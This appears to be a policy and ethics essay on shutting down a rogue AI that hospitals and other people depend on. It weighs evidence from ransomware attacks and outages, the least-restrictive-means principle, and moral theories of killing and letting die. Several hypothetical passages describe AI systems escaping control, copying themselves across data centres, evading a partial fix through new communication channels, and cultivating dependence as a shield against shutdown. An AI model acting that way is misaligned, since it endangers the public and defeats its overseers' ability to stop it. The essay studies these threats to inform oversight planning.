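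Six days after the attack, the criminals handed over the decryption key without being paid. Many of the files might otherwise have been lost for good. Security specialists confirmed on 21 May that the key worked, the HSE started recovering its systems the next day, and by 21 September it had restored all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications (Irish Post, *Independent report finds there was no one responsible for cybersecurity in HSE*). This took 130 days from the attack, compared with an average of 70 for organisations in general, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The HSE had no documented plan for rebuilding its systems after an attack on this scale, and staff had to clean each machine before reconnecting it.

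No one has published an estimate that separates the disruption caused by the attack from the disruption caused by the shutdown. The Stack reports that the ransomware affected more than 80% of the HSE's computers and other IT. If so, most of the disruption over the following months would have happened even without the shutdown. The shutdown itself probably did most of its harm in the first days and weeks, when it also took away systems the attackers hadn't damaged. But it may have stopped them from encrypting more.

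There is little evidence on whether the attack caused deaths. The HSE's chief executive, Paul Reid, said there was no indication that any patient had died because of it, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. That doesn't establish that nobody died, because a patient whose cancer treatment started late might not die for years, and people might not connect the death with a computer failure in 2021.

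### How losing computers affects patients

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) looked for deaths more systematically. They built a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals and linked it to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

The study compares each attacked hospital with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. Criminals may pick hospitals that were already badly run, so a comparison with all other hospitals could mislead. The study measures deaths among patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because ambulances often take new patients elsewhere during an attack, and those who are still admitted may be sicker or healthier than usual.

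When ransomware hits a hospital, the number of patients treated falls by 17–24% in the first week and recovers within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital, deaths rise by 34–38%. SecureWorld (2024), describing an earlier version of the paper, reports that about three in every 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay, and about four do during an attack. That version estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. The national total is small because most hospitals were never attacked, but about one extra death per 100 patients is a serious risk for anyone in a hospital when its computers fail.

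SecureWorld also describes what can go wrong when a hospital's computers are off. Doctors may not know which drugs a patient is taking or is allergic to. Staff have to carry laboratory results by hand, and nurses can't monitor patients from a distance, so they may miss a sudden decline. These problems can occur whether a criminal or the hospital's own staff turned off the computers.

The study could not measure how many of the deaths were due to defensive shutdowns. During an attack, ransomware disables some systems and staff disconnect others to protect them, and billing records don't distinguish between the two. The 34–38% increase is best treated as their combined effect. A planned shutdown with staff already briefed would probably do less harm, while one that also removed an AI the nurses relied on might do more.

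There is some evidence that security measures can harm patients even when the computers keep running. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes a study in *Health Services Research* that found more heart attack patients died in the months and years after a hospital had a data breach. A breach exposes records but need not switch anything off. The study attributes the extra deaths to changes hospitals made to their security afterwards, not to the hackers. Extra login steps, for example, could delay a test by a few minutes. But hospitals that suffer breaches may differ from others in other ways, so this explanation is possible but not established.

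In July 2024, hospitals lost computers without any attack when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines around the world. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* detected disruption at 759 US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers had been regularly checking whether hospitals' internet-connected systems responded. More than a fifth of the outages they detected involved services that patients use directly. This Week Health's *UCSD Study* (2025) reports that 34% of hospitals were affected, with a median downtime of about five hours and some outages of more than 48 hours.

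This event is a closer example than ransomware of what a defensive shutdown alone might do, since no criminal was destroying files and the fix was known within hours. But the researchers were looking from outside, so they could not see internal systems that had no connection to the internet, and they did not measure deaths or injuries. The best study of patient harm can't isolate the effect of shutting systems down, so neither source shows how much a shutdown alone harms patients.

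Much of the difference between these cases is probably due to how long the outages lasted. Postponing radiotherapy for weeks is much more harmful than postponing routine surgery for five hours.

### Cutting mobile phone service

The US government also has a procedure for switching off mobile networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels in case someone tried to set off a bomb by phone. They did not warn the phone companies or the public. A presidential advisory committee called for a proper process, and in March 2006 a federal communications agency approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303).

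Under SOP 303, officials such as a state's homeland security adviser send a request to shut down phone service to a national coordinating centre. The centre asks a set of questions to check that the request is genuine and the shutdown necessary, then passes it to the phone companies and later tells them when to restore service. A shutdown can cover one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area.

The most serious side effect of switching off mobile networks is that it can block emergency calls. An American mobile phone can normally reach 911 through any compatible network in range, even if the caller's own provider has no signal, but not when every provider in the area has switched off. In 2012, about 70% of US emergency calls came from mobile phones, and the share has grown since. A shutdown across a city could therefore stop most people there from calling an ambulance, including anyone injured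 in the attack that officials were trying to prevent.

A narrower measure might, in theory, block the incoming calls and messages that could trigger a bomb while still letting people make emergency calls. Outsiders can't tell whether SOP 303 provides for this, because the government has released it only with most of the text blacked out. A privacy group sued for the full version, but in 2015 a federal appeals court largely sided with the government, which argued that publication could endanger lives.

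There are no published figures on how many emergency calls a shutdown under SOP 303 has blocked. The best-known deliberate mobile shutdown in the United States happened outside that procedure. In August 2011, San Francisco's BART rail system turned off mobile service in several underground stations for about three hours to disrupt a protest. Passengers could still use the intercoms on trains or find staff, but couldn't call 911 from their own phones.

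The BART shutdown led the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone networks, to open an inquiry. The Center for Democracy and Technology and its allies used the inquiry to attack SOP 303 as "flatly unconstitutional" (Bankston, 2012). They argued mainly that cutting off a network violates free speech because it silences everyone on it. The danger to emergency callers is a separate objection that would remain even if a court found the procedure lawful.

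The government has a good reason to keep part of SOP 303 secret, since anyone who knew the centre's questions could try to fake a request and cut off a city's mobile service. Ambulance services and hospitals can prepare without seeing those questions, but they need to know how large an area a shutdown might cover, how long it might last and who would tell them about it when their own phones aren't working.

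## What does the least-restrictive-means principle require?

The least-restrictive-means principle requires an authority to choose the measure that burdens people least among those that would work. If revoking a login would stop a rogue AI, the authority should not close the whole data centre. The principle comes from human rights law and public health ethics, where it limits what governments may do to people who might spread a disease. It is hardest to apply when the mildest measure is also less likely to work.

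Lawyers and ethicists usually combine it with several other requirements:

| Requirement | Applied to an AI shutdown |
|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Officials act to prevent serious harm, not to punish a company |
| Effectiveness | The measure will probably stop the AI |
| Necessity | No milder measure would do the same job |
| Proportionality | The expected benefit outweighs the harm to dependents |
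| Non-discrimination | Restrictions follow the danger, not people's race or nationality |
| Time limits | The measure ends as soon as the danger allows |
| Review | Someone independent can check the order and end it |
| Reciprocity | Society supports the people who bear the burden |

A measure can fail one of these tests before anyone looks for a milder alternative. For example, an internet shutdown that a capable AI could work around would probably fail the effectiveness test. The second cordon around San Francisco's Chinatown failed the tests of both effectiveness and non-discrimination.

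### Where the requirements come from

The fullest legal list is in the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The principles are not a treaty themselves, but they interpret one, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights such as life, free movement and free expression. A group of international law experts adopted them in 1984, according to Temple Law School's *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations*, which calls them influential.

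Under the Siracusa Principles, a restriction is necessary only if it has a ground the Covenant recognises, responds to a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The state must use "no more restrictive means than are required" and must justify the restriction. People must be able to challenge abuses.

Governments may restrict rights further in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but more conditions then apply. The law must already set out how an emergency is declared. No measure may be more severe, last longer or cover a wider area than is strictly necessary, so a government that needs to cut power to one district may not black out the whole region for convenience. The legislature must review the measures promptly and at regular intervals. Some rights, including the right to life, remain in force throughout.

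Each emergency measure must also address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger. Fear of a potential danger is not enough. This rule is hard to apply to an AI that has copied itself into several data centres but hasn't yet hurt anyone. A sensible reading is that officials need evidence about the particular system, such as stolen credentials or unauthorised copies, and cannot rely on a general fear of advanced AI.

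The European Court of Human Rights applied the principle strictly in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005). Eie Enhorn learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had already infected another man. A medical officer told him to inform his sexual partners, use condoms and keep his medical appointments. He missed five appointments that autumn, and in February 1995 a Swedish court ordered him into compulsory isolation in a hospital. The courts kept renewing the order for almost seven years, but he ran away several times and so spent only about a year and a half in hospital.

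The Court held that a state may detain someone to stop an infection only if the disease is dangerous to public health or safety and detention is the last resort, meaning that the state has considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. HIV was clearly dangerous, but the Swedish government gave no example of a milder measure it had considered after February 1995. The Court also found that such a long order did not strike a fair balance between Enhorn's liberty and the protection of others. It awarded him €12,000 in damages.

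A government that went straight to a broad AI shutdown could lose a case in the same way, even if the shutdown was the right choice, because it had no record of the alternatives it considered. The record can be very short. For example, an official could note in a few minutes that revoking credentials would not work because the AI could create new ones.

Judge Jean-Paul Costa agreed with the result but thought the Court should have named the milder measures. He also pointed out a contradiction in Sweden's position, asking why the authorities apparently made so little effort to find Enhorn when he ran away if he was so dangerous, and why they kept extending the order if he had infected nobody while he was free. The US order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026 had a similar weakness. Anthropic found that other models could write the same exploit, and those models stayed online.

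The Court is less demanding about some other rights. In a case about compulsory vaccination in the Czech Republic, it asked whether the authorities had exceeded their wide margin of discretion. It did not treat the existence of a less prescriptive policy as decisive, according to legalblog.ie's *Health [ECHR]*. A government defending an AI shutdown would probably cite this case, since losing a service is not detention. That argument would be much weaker against a patient whose life depended on the service.

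Human rights law mainly binds governments, so a company that withdraws its own model may not have to meet these tests. Ethical versions of the principle are easier to apply to companies and cover more kinds of harm. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, propose five conditions for overriding a value such as liberty or justice to protect public health. The measure must be effective, proportionate and necessary, it must infringe other values as little as possible, and officials must explain it to the people affected whenever they can. The values considered include privacy and fairness as well as liberty, which suits AI shutdowns because most people who depend on the system would lose care or income rather than freedom of movement.

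In the same year, the Canadian physician Ross Upshur proposed a shorter framework, which NCCHPP's *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* (2016) summarises. Its four principles are preventing harm to others, using the least restrictive means, reciprocity and transparency.

### Must officials try the milder measure first?

Upshur would allow more coercive methods "only when less coercive methods have failed". The World Health Organization similarly regards compulsory isolation of people with drug-resistant tuberculosis as justified only after all voluntary measures have failed, according to the Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*.

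Childress and colleagues require officials to believe in good faith that a coercive measure is necessary and to be able to give reasons for this belief. In many situations, officials don't have to try the alternatives first.

The looser rule is better for an AI that is resisting control. A failed attempt to stop it gives the AI more time and may reveal what its opponents can do. OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate within days of the company's partial repair in July 2026. Upshur's rule makes more sense for an accident that develops slowly, such as a scheduling agent that keeps double-booking operating theatres. The hospital could restrict the agent first and shut it down only if that doesn't fix the problem.

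### What society owes to the people who bear the burden

Reciprocity includes help before a restriction as well as compensation afterwards. In Upshur's version, society must help people do what it asks of them and make up for the income or time they lose. *The Principle of Reciprocity* (2014), a briefing from Quebec's public health institute (INSPQ), draws on the philosopher Lawrence Becker to explain that a good response should fit the recipient's needs and be proportional to what that person gave up.

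Both points affect how a government should treat people who depend on an AI. A credit on next month's bill does not meet the needs of someone whose ventilator battery is running out. If compensation depended only on financial losses, most of it would go to large businesses, even though a patient who missed a week of treatment might have sacrificed far more.

People who depend on a rogue AI have an especially strong claim to support. Upshur's first principle, which he takes from John Stuart Mill, allows a government to restrict people to stop them from harming others. That can justify quarantining someone who may be infectious. But a patient who relies on an AI for monitoring usually endangers nobody, and loses the service to make other people safer.

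The Siracusa Principles call for compensating people who suffered injustice during an emergency or because of it, whereas Upshur would compensate anyone who carries the burden. A clinic that had to close for a week because of a justified, well-run shutdown might receive nothing under the Siracusa Principles but something under Upshur's approach. Upshur's approach is fairer, because the clinic suffered a loss from a shutdown that protected everyone.

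A stronger form of reciprocity allows a restriction only if support is provided. INSPQ cites Nigel Eastman, who argued in 1994 that society has no right to take away psychiatric patients' liberty for treatment if it doesn't provide enough resources to treat them. Applied rigidly to AI, this rule would forbid a government that had prepared no fallbacks from stopping a rogue system, which could leave the patients the rule is meant to protect in greater danger. A more reasonable rule would allow an urgent shutdown but hold officials responsible for failing to prepare when they had the chance.

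In *Your Liberty or Your Life*, Viens, Bensimon and Upshur (2009) argue that reciprocity should govern how far restrictions go and can motivate people to comply with them. The Liberians who broke quarantine because food hadn't arrived are some evidence that reciprocity can affect compliance.

### When the milder measure works less well

Suppose suspending an AI's accounts would prevent 60% of the deaths it might cause, while closing the data centres it uses would prevent 80%. It isn't obvious whether the suspension counts as an alternative to the closure.

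Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that under the conditions Childress and colleagues set, the least-restrictive-means principle compares only measures that are equally effective. The less harmful of two such measures is clearly better. But if the more harmful measure is also more effective, the principle does not determine which to choose.

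They illustrate this with an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of cost and a quarantine that produces 20 units of benefit for 10 of cost. The campaign has a far better ratio of benefit to cost, but the quarantine does twice as much good and has a slightly higher net benefit, 10 units to 9. Choosing between them requires a judgement about proportionality.

Allen and Selgelid also distinguish the harm a measure does from the benefits people lose when officials choose a weaker one. Under the strict principle, only the harm counts. A dispute over banning trans fats, an unhealthy ingredient in some processed foods, shows why the lost benefits matter too. The ethicist David Resnik argued that a ban might be unnecessary because education and labelling could work just as well. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that people would very probably die while governments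 waited to find out. In an AI emergency, the equivalent deaths would be those the AI caused after a milder measure failed to stop it.

Another ethicist, Nancy Kass, offers a more flexible version. As Allen and Selgelid report, she would require the approach that poses fewer risks to liberty, privacy, opportunity and justice, "assuming benefits are not significantly reduced". This lets officials accept a small loss of effectiveness to spare people a large burden, but they still have to decide how large a loss is significant. A drop from 80% to 60% would lose a quarter of the benefit, which most people would probably consider significant if many lives were at stake.

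Officials can also justify the measure they prefer by changing the goal. A regional blackout may be the only way to be certain of deleting every copy of the AI, but disconnecting hospital networks might be enough if the goal is to stop the AI from reaching them. Officials should therefore settle on the goal before they compare measures, and explain why a less ambitious one would not be enough.

Containing a rogue AI may require several measures at once. Allen and Selgelid would apply the least-restrictive-means principle only among measures with the same specific purpose, such as preventing the spread of a disease. Revoking an AI's credentials limits what it can do, whereas segmenting a network limits where it can go, so an operator who needs to do both can't drop one just because the other is milder.

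Allen and Selgelid are also sceptical of Childress and colleagues' view that the whole burden of proof falls on whoever wants the more coercive measure. In their view, someone who proposes a milder alternative should also have evidence that it would work, because waiting for proof can lead to deaths. They suggest judging how well a measure meets each condition instead of asking only whether it passes or fails. Officials could then give some weight to a milder measure that would probably work, without having to treat it as certain to succeed or ignore it.

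### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can help when one measure is milder and the other more effective:

Net lives saved = (probability of catastrophe × deaths if it happens × share averted) − deaths caused by the measure

In an invented example, a rogue AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A targeted stop would avert 60% of the resulting deaths but cause 5 others, perhaps among patients who lost their monitoring. A broad stop would avert 80% but cause 30.

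| Deaths if catastrophe happens | Measure | Expected deaths averted | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Targeted stop | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 1,000 | Broad stop | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 10,000 | Targeted stop | 600 | 5 | 595 |
| 10,000 | Broad stop | 800 | 30 | 770 |

The targeted stop is slightly better when 1,000 lives are at stake, but the broad stop is much better when 10,000 are. The broad stop always causes 25 more deaths than the targeted stop, but the number of extra deaths it averts grows with the size of the threat. The two are equal when the catastrophe would kill 1,250 people.

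Better preparation can also change the answer. If backup batteries and extra nurses reduced the deaths caused by the broad stop from 30 to 20, the broad stop would save a net 60 lives in the smaller catastrophe and become the better choice.

The probability is the least reliable estimate because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. With 1,000 lives at stake, the targeted stop is better at the estimated 10%, but the broad stop becomes better above 12.5%, and no expert could reliably tell those two probabilities apart. With 10,000 lives at stake, the broad stop is better unless the probability is below 1.25%, so officials can be much more confident in that result. They should check how far each estimate could be wrong before the answer changes.

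The calculation also treats likely deaths and possible deaths alike. If the estimates are right, the broad stop will cause about 30 deaths whether or not the AI would have caused a catastrophe. Nine times out of ten it wouldn't have, so the stop would kill those people without saving anyone. A government might still be right to act, just as people are right to buy fire insurance for houses that never burn down, but it would have to defend its decision to the families of the people it had killed.

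The calculation leaves out rights, injuries, lost income and restrictions on free expression. It counts a death that officials cause the same as one they fail to prevent, though many people think the two are morally different. No total can settle whether officials may ever knowingly kill bystanders.

It also ignores who bears the harm. The 5 deaths from the targeted stop could all be among people on ventilators in one poor district. Childress and colleagues list the fair distribution of burdens separately from the greatest overall benefit, so a measure can do well on one and badly on the other. Allen and Selgelid give the example of a tax on sugary drinks that applies only in poor areas, which might be less fair than a nationwide ban even though a tax usually sounds milder. Similarly, slowing an AI service for a whole city could be fairer than cutting it off in one neighbourhood.

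### Is there time to look for the mildest measure?

Gruetzemacher warns that some loss-of-control incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. An AI might therefore do its damage while officials are still comparing options.

In the worked example, a delay could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose 10,000 lives are at stake and officials spend an hour looking for a milder measure than the broad stop. If the AI spreads during that hour and the share of deaths they can avert falls from 80% to 60%, the delay adds 200 expected deaths. Finding an equally effective measure that harmed nobody would save only the 30 people the broad stop would have killed.

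This is a strong argument against starting the search during an emergency, but officials can do most of the search beforehand. They can list the available measures, estimate how many people each would harm and rank them from mildest to most severe. Gruetzemacher's three classes are a rough version of such a ranking. When an incident begins, officials would choose the mildest measure that seemed likely to work, without having to try milder ones first.

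A ranking can go out of date, though. Withdrawing a model used mainly to write advertisements may be a mild measure in January but a severe one by June if a hundred hospitals have started using it. Officials would need to update their estimates as people came to depend on new systems.

Officials would also need to decide what evidence justifies each measure. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with little independent checking. In an emergency, officials might therefore get much of their evidence from the company whose product they were considering shutting down, which could have reasons to play down the danger.

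Reviewing an order after it is issued can correct some mistakes made in a hurry. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take action proportionate to an incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would count as denied if the secretary did not respond. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill therefore allows both a fast shutdown and later review, but only the company could seek that review, not a hospital that relied on the model.

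A review should also ask whether a broad measure is still necessary. In *Enhorn*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the grounds for detention disappear once the conditions that justified it are no longer met. An AI shutdown could become unnecessary much sooner than a quarantine. If an operator closes ten data centres at 2 a.m. and engineers trace the AI to one of them by noon, the operator should reopen the other nine as soon as the engineers have checked them.

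Five days is still too long for someone who can manage without a service for only a few minutes. Review might shorten the outage for a business or lead to compensation for a family, but it can't protect a patient who needs continuous monitoring. That patient's safety depends on what officials and hospitals arranged before the order.

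## When is it permissible to harm bystanders to stop a rogue AI?

Suppose a rogue AI has taken control of a city's water-treatment plant and is about to poison the supply, which would kill about 1,000 people. Officials can stop it in time only by closing the data centre where it runs. That data centre also runs patient monitoring for several hospitals, and doctors expect that if it closes, five patients will die before nurses can take over the monitoring.

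Most people would probably close the data centre. Philosophers disagree about why this is permissible, and their explanations lead to different conclusions when fewer lives are at stake or when the service belongs to the hospital.

### Counting lives

One view is that officials should do whatever leaves the fewest people dead, using the kind of calculation in the previous section. *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (McMahan 1993) gives a good reason to take this view seriously. Suppose killing one person would save two. McMahan doubts that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole extra life lost if they let the two die.

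But counting lives would also permit things that most people find appalling. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) describes a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She also imagines doctors who kill someone to make a serum from his body that would save several others. Anyone who would close the data centre purely because doing so would save more lives has to explain why these killings are wrong.

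The philosopher Warren Quinn rejected the view that others may kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you would lose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, he argued that this would leave you no real say over your own body, which would effectively belong to the community.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

The doctrine of double effect offers a way to distinguish the officials from the judge. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but don't intend, even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. In Foot's definition, people intend both their aim and their means of achieving it. The judge needs the innocent man to die, and would have to kill him some other way if the hanging failed. Closing the data centre, however, would stop the AI just as well if every patient survived.

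Officials can test a plan by asking whether it would still work if no bystander were hurt. Cutting off a hospital to frighten other companies into handing over their systems would fail the test if the threat depended on the patients' suffering. Harming patients in the hope that an AI trained to protect them would surrender would also fail.

Harm isn't permissible just because it is unintended. In war, McMahan (1994) notes, it may also have to meet further conditions, such as being minimal and proportionate. Foot gives the real example of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They didn't want to kill anyone, but she regards them as murderers because earning a living can't justify causing deaths. A company that kept a rogue model running for the revenue, knowing it would kill people, would be no better than the merchants.

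Foot eventually concluded that intention was not the main issue. She imagines five hospital patients who need a certain gas to survive. Making it would release deadly fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be an unintended side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong. This example makes the officials' action harder to justify, because they would also be saving many people by doing something that kills a few as a side effect.

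### Duties not to harm and duties to help

Foot's own explanation is that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The doctors who make the gas injure one person to help five. By contrast, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track with five people on it and a track with one. He will injure somebody either way, so he should injure as few people as he can.

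So it matters who built the AI. If the developer's own system is about to poison the city, the developer seems to be in the driver's position, since it will have killed 1,000 people if it does nothing and five if it closes the data centre. A government that had no part in building the AI would be rescuing people, which puts it closer to the doctors. But it would be strange if the company that created the danger had more freedom to kill bystanders than the government trying to end it.

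The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Jason Hanna in which someone has poisoned a teapot and now regrets it. She must warn the person who will drink from it, even if this means leaving five strangers to drown. But it seems wrong for her to drive over an unconscious man lying across the only road, even to save five people who are about to drink the tea. A developer that has lost control of its AI is more like the poisoner than the driver in the trolley problem. It has an especially strong duty to stop the AI, but no special permission to kill bystanders to do so.

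Foot leaves open what people may do when a great many lives are at stake. Someone who accepts her view could therefore close the data centre to save 1,000 people, but would be much more reluctant to do so to save ten.

The decision is easier when the bystanders would die anyway. In another of Foot's examples, a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with his head inside, and rising floodwater will drown him along with everyone trapped behind him. She thinks the others may use dynamite to get out, because he will die either way. If the AI is about to disable the hospitals' monitoring anyway, closing the data centre may shorten the five patients' lives by only a few hours. Officials should therefore compare what would happen to the patients with and without a shutdown.

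### Does switching off a service kill people?

We have assumed so far that closing the data centre injures the patients. Closing it might instead count as ceasing to help them, which would be easier to justify.

Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes two versions of McMahan's best-known example, in which someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put there. If the person's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy has killed him. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan thinks she has only let him die, although she made the same physical movement.

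According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that removing someone's protection counts as letting them die only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the protection either still needs something more from that person or isn't working yet. The table applies this test to several kinds of shutdown.

| Shutdown | Who provides what people lose | Killing or letting die? |
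|---|---|---|
| A developer withdraws a model that it runs on its own computers | The developer, which supplies computing for every answer | Letting die |
| A government disables a model that a hospital runs on its own machines | The hospital | Killing |
| A power company cuts off a district | The company, but its customers have paid | Unclear |
| An electromagnetic pulse destroys a patient's ventilator | The patient | Killing |

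Together with Foot's distinction, this makes it fairly clear that the developer in the first case should withdraw the model. It would be withdrawing help from the hospital's patients to stop its own system from killing other people, and the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to help. A government that disables a hospital's own machines would be harming some people to rescue others, and would need much higher stakes to justify it.

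McMahan allows one person to act on another's behalf, so under his test a government that closes a data centre at the developer's request merely allows the patients to die, while one that closes it against the developer's wishes may be killing them. It is hard to see why the developer's consent should matter so much to a patient, who loses the same service either way.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, make a similar objection. McMahan counts aid as still needing something from its provider if it uses resources that "properly belong" to that provider. But deciding what properly belongs to someone already involves judging what they may do with it, so the test is partly circular. On Persson and Savulescu's alternative, you count as letting something happen only if it would have happened anyway had you made no decision. Any shutdown that ends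 a working service and leads to deaths would then count as killing. They don't think this makes a shutdown wrong, because they deny that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die.

A compromise seems most reasonable. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category, harder to justify than failing to help but easier to justify than doing harm directly. On this view, withdrawing a hospital's AI requires a stronger reason than never offering it, but a weaker one than blowing up the hospital's computers while patients are connected to them.

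Officials should be wary of their first reaction to such cases, because wording can change it. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. The safer plan was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22% when it was described as meaning that 400 would die. Officials could similarly find a shutdown more acceptable if told that patients will be "no longer supported" than if told that the shutdown will kill them.

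### What people were promised and what they gave up

Quinn's example of a helpful neighbour, retold by Woollard, shows how a history of dependence can matter. A man usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One night he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the elderly neighbour freezes to death. The man has let the neighbour die, and most people would probably excuse him.

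Suppose the neighbour had a second heater and sold it because the man promised to come every night. The man still hasn't attacked anyone, but he helped to create the danger, so the emergency excuses him less than it did before. A developer would be in a similar position if it promised a hospital uninterrupted monitoring and the hospital gave up its night staff as a result. On McMahan's 1993 account, as Persson and Savulescu quote it, withdrawing aid counts as letting die only if the person withdrawing it did not cause the need for it.

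Losing skills can have the same effect. Persson and Savulescu imagine a patient whose body has adapted so fully to a drug that the shock of stopping it would kill him before his disease did. They regard stopping the drug as killing him because it creates a new cause of death. If the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates was a real loss of skill, withdrawing a hospital's AI could likewise leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. The developer can say that removing the benefit the AI added is only withdrawing its help, but it can't say the same of this extra loss.

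A developer's promise to a hospital doesn't give the hospital the right to have a rogue AI kept running. Foot points out that even the strictest duty to help, such as the duty to feed one's own starving children, doesn't permit murder. But a developer that encouraged hospitals to rely on its AI needs a better reason to withdraw it suddenly than one that told them to keep a fallback, and it owes their patients more afterwards.

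### What the law of war requires

Military planners face a similar problem when they attack something civilians also need. The main treaty rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*.

Article 51 bans attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian losses, and call off the attack if those losses turn out to be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit.

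Most of this applies easily to a shutdown. Officials should check that the AI is in the data centre before closing it, and reopen the centre if they later find that the AI isn't there. The exception to the duty to warn matters more than it does in most wars, because a public warning could help the AI escape. Officials could still brief a few hospital managers privately.

Article 54 protects things people need to survive, such as food and drinking-water installations. An army may not attack them or put them out of use to deny them to civilians. According to *Objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), the ban covers disabling them even when the operation doesn't count as an attack. Installations that directly support the enemy's military action are an exception, but even then an army may not do anything expected to leave civilians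 so short of food or water that they starve or have to move.

No military advantage can outweigh that last limit, but for AI it should be a very strong presumption instead of an absolute ban. Its strictness is attractive because it would stop officials from shutting down an AI that runs a city's water pumps until they had arranged another supply. If the AI was about to poison the water, however, an absolute ban could be disastrous, because officials who obeyed it might lose the people it was meant to protect and not just a military advantage. Officials who break the rule should have to show that waiting would have killed more people.

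The comparison also fails because the treaty covers acts of violence in armed conflict, and cancelling a company's account is not one. A commander may also accept some civilian deaths to capture a bridge, but officials who stop a rogue AI are trying to save lives. They should therefore be able to identify the lives at risk, and a vague strategic benefit shouldn't be enough to justify harming bystanders.

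The greatest difference between attacking an enemy in war and shutting down an AI at home is who could have protected the bystanders in advance. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each side to keep its military sites away from crowded areas and to protect the civilians under its control. An attacking army can't do this for the enemy's civilians, but a government that shuts down an AI at home is responsible for both the shutdown and the preparation. It can't fairly call harm to patients unavoidable if it let hospitals depend on the system for years without a fallback.

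### Dependence as a shield

Shutting down an AI system does more damage when many people depend on it, and everyone who would suffer has a reason to oppose the shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists dependence among the properties that make a system hard to switch off, and compares such systems to banks that are "too big to fail". According to the essay, emotional attachment to AI will create perhaps as much resistance as economic dependence. The campaign to keep GPT-4o gives this some support, although the model was not accused of going rogue.

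If officials shut down an AI only when they expect to save more people than they kill, every new hospital that relies on it further protects it from shutdown. A rogue AI could exploit this by offering hospitals free monitoring and encouraging them to remove their manual controls. Its owner could gain the same protection without planning to. The essay notes that developers competing for market share already have a reason to make their products indispensable, and most are presumably just trying to sell something useful.

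Philosophers have studied a similar problem in self-defence. *Libertarianism, Self-Defense, and Innocent Shields* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) describes an attacker who positions an innocent person so that the victim can't fight back without endangering that person. Many people think the victim may still fight back, as long as any harm to the innocent person is a side effect. By this reasoning, officials may sometimes shut down an AI that is using patients as a shield. This doesn't imply that the patients' deaths count for less than other people's.

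Some people argue that an attack that kills civilians is easier to justify if the enemy is using them as shields. An article in Boston Review describes two such arguments about Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza. One is that whoever uses civilians as shields is responsible for their deaths, so the attacker needn't count them. The other is that defeating the tactic is itself a benefit of the attack. *On the Morality of Killing Human Shields* (2026) rightly rejects the argument from responsibility. Even if a rogue AI's owner is to blame when a patient dies in a shutdown, the death is just as bad for the patient, who did nothing to lose the right to protection. The law of war likewise requires attackers to take precautions to spare human shields, even when the enemy has broken Article 51's ban on using them.

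### Committing in advance to stop

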